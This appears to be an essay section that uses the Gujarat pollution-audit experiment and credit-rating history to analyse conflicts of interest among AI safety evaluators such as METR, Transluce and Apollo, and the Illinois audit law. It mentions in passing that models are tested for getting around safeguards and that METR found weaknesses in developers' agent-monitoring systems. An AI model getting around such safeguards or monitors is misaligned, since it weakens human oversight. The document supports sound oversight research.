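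The experiment covered 473 factories for two years. For factories under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

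Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system, where auditors didn't expect it. For particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, auditors there had reported 73% of factories as emitting between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit, and only 7% as exceeding it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

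Some of the false readings did not favour the client. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that some auditors wrote down a figure just inside the limit because it took less work than measuring a very low one.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

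Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found a similar effect, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every factory in it got all the parts. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still win clients by being known as lenient. They also report that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further, but this evidence is weaker than the rest because all the auditors in the new system became eligible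 for the bonus at the same time.

Much of what a safety evaluator reports can be checked by repeating the measurement, as with a pollution reading. For example, a second team can rerun a test of whether a model gets around a safeguard. Nobody can check an estimated chance of catastrophe this way, so the Gujarat results apply more directly to evaluators' test results than to the probabilities evaluators infer from those results.

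### When borrowers began to pay for their own ratings

Credit ratings are closer to probability reports, because a rating agency uses letter grades to express how likely a borrower is to repay. The agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but around 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit. The link to fees is hard to explain if ratings rose only because paying issuers gave S&P more information, which could be an honest reason to raise them.

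Duflo and colleagues cite two further comparisons. Strobl and Xia found that the ratings of an agency paid by issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business, so the agency had better estimates than the ones it sold. The gap between the two teams' estimates predicted later downgrades.

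### The terms for AI evaluators in late 2026

AI developers choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did, but some evaluators refuse developers' money. METR gets most of its funding from donations, and doesn't accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. It takes no payment for assessing a company's risks, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months (METR's *Updates*).

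Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators are involved and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require redactions.

Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so Accenture could lose more than the evaluation fees if the two companies fell out. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.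 The researchers in Gujarat had to raise the central fund themselves.

In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and Transluce details its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | What the company can hold back | What happens next |
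|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Some non-public information | METR has reviewed several risk reports in turn |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Details still being worked out | No reporting standards yet |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | A fuller assessment in early 2027 |
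| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The law sets rules on publication | A new audit every year |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. Transluce will give its complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see the parts that aren't published.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that, under its terms, it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

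NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that evaluators could talk freely only with approved employees and couldn't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

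OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. A firm that might sell itself to the developer it assesses has a large outside stake, although Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

### Audits required by law or pledge

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the developer must hire the auditor, as factories do in Gujarat. The rule will apply from January 2028 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

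According to the law firm Akerman, the auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published safety protocols. The answer is yes or no, and a second auditor could check it. But a developer can follow a weak protocol perfectly, and an auditor can honestly confirm this while believing that the model is dangerous.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed it, and OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so each company is negotiating its own terms with the evaluators it chooses.

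Evaluators have started to propose standards. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, proposes grading audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest grade resembles the limited outside testing that developers already allow, and the highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Readers could learn from such grades how much an auditor was able to see, which matters when two auditors both report "no serious problem" after very different amounts of access.

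### What "low" leaves out

Evaluators and developers usually describe the risk of catastrophe in words. For example, Anthropic described the risk for automated research as "very low" in a report that METR reviewed in May 2026.

Readers can disagree widely about what such words mean. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 intelligence report had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved that phrase what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

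To score a rating such as "low", someone must first convert it to a probability. If an evaluator rates a model's risk of causing a harm as "low" and the model then causes it, the evaluator's Brier score is about 0.98 if "low" means 1%, but 0.81 if it means 10%. The scorer's choice of probability would affect the score more than most of the differences between evaluators.

An evaluator who describes risk in words can also slant her report without saying anything she thinks is false. If she believes the risk is 4% and thinks both "low" and "moderate" are defensible, she can choose the one her client prefers.

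Anthropic's account of its own progress shows how a carefully worded statement can be true and still omit something important. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the confidential version the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its defence, Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and it had shown METR the fuller version.

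There are reasons to avoid giving numerical probabilities. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for settled measurements, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A figure like 0.7% might also suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

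An evaluator can express that uncertainty with a range, or use words and publish a scale that defines them. Readers need the scale to check her ratings against outcomes. Suppose "low" means between 1% and 10%, and she applies it to forty claims that will soon resolve, such as whether a model will get around a particular safeguard within a month. At most about four should come true. If ten do, and the claims are independent, her ratings were almost certainly too low, because even at 10% each, the chance of ten or more is only about one in 200.

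### Does reputation already keep evaluators honest?

The argument for trusting reputation to keep evaluators honest is that a developer can't reassure the public with approval from an evaluator known to approve everything, so it should choose one with a record of independence. An evaluator that expects to assess many models also has more to lose from one unreliable report than it could gain by pleasing one client.

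Some evaluators have behaved as this argument predicts. METR staff found new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and METR published summaries of both exercises. Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the assessments, Apollo's head of research said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted their full scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whether or not the criticism was fair, Apollo made it while its staff still needed access at OpenAI.

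But repeat business can also reward leniency. Gujarat's auditors had careers and reputations to protect, and the regulator could take away their licences for false reports. The rules also barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. These safeguards failed because the factories wanted passing reports and the regulator distrusted the audits so much that it barely used them. An evaluator's reputation for accuracy is valuable only if someone whose decisions affect the evaluator reads the reports and eventually learns which ones were wrong.

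AI evaluators have more attentive readers than Gujarat's auditors did, but those readers may wait decades to learn whether a risk rating of "low" was right. Until then, they can judge an evaluator mainly by its methods and its willingness to criticise. An evaluator could satisfy them by criticising small faults, such as a missing document, while understating the overall risk.

METR's critics doubt that refusing money is enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

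These ties, which METR itself disclosed, suggest that it has some outside stake, but they don't show that any of its reports was dishonest. With $71 million in commitments, METR can afford to lose a client, but it needs a developer's permission to assess an unreleased model. Its donors may also hope for particular findings, and some of them support METR because they worry about AI.

### Independent payment, repeat checks, publication and whistleblowers

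Paying evaluators independently gives them one less reason to please the developer. In the earlier formula for a report with an outside stake, it makes B smaller, which reduces the shading even if nobody scores the report. This is an advantage for questions about catastrophe. However, paying from a pool does little if the developer still chooses the evaluators. A levy on AI companies, with a regulator choosing the evaluator for each model, would come closer to what Gujarat tried. Random assignment would be harder than it was there, because few organisations have the skills to assess a frontier model.

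Repeat checks deter an evaluator from misreporting because she might get caught. If she misreports ten results and a second team repeats a random fifth of her tests, there is an 89% chance that it repeats at least one of the ten. Transluce's published terms don't include such a check. OpenAI may get a partial one, because Apollo and METR are both due to look for misbehaviour during training. If each writes down its conclusions before seeing the other's, a large disagreement would be worth investigating.

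Second opinions could reveal bias even in reports that no event will check. Suppose an evaluator paid by the developer and an independently funded one see the same evidence and each estimate the probability of catastrophe for twenty models. If the developer-paid evaluator gives the lower number nineteen times, we would have reason to suspect that the fee matters, even without a catastrophe. Jiang, Stanford and Xie detected the effect of issuers' fees in a similar way, by comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Comparing the evaluators wouldn't show which one was right, since the independent one could be overestimating the risk, but it would give stronger evidence of the fee's effect if the gap appeared only after the developer began to pay.

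Publication rights let an evaluator report findings the developer would rather keep private, but how much of the evidence readers can check varies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their best internal models, and except where the report says otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In its November assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers.

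An evaluator's right to disclose that a redaction mattered is a useful safeguard, because a developer that hides a great deal will look secretive. But it doesn't help readers judge whether the evaluator weighed the hidden evidence honestly. A second evaluator with the same access could judge that, as could a board committee that receives the full report and has the expertise to assess it.

Whistleblower protection matters most when a developer hides something from the evaluator. An honest evaluator who never sees a failed test will report too low a probability, however she is paid. The Illinois law gives employees confidential ways to report safety concerns and protects those who do, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These provisions could be especially useful where an evaluator can speak freely only with approved staff. They will probably help more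 with concealed facts than with biased judgements, because an employee can more easily prove that a test result is missing than that a risk her employer called "low" should have been put at 5%.
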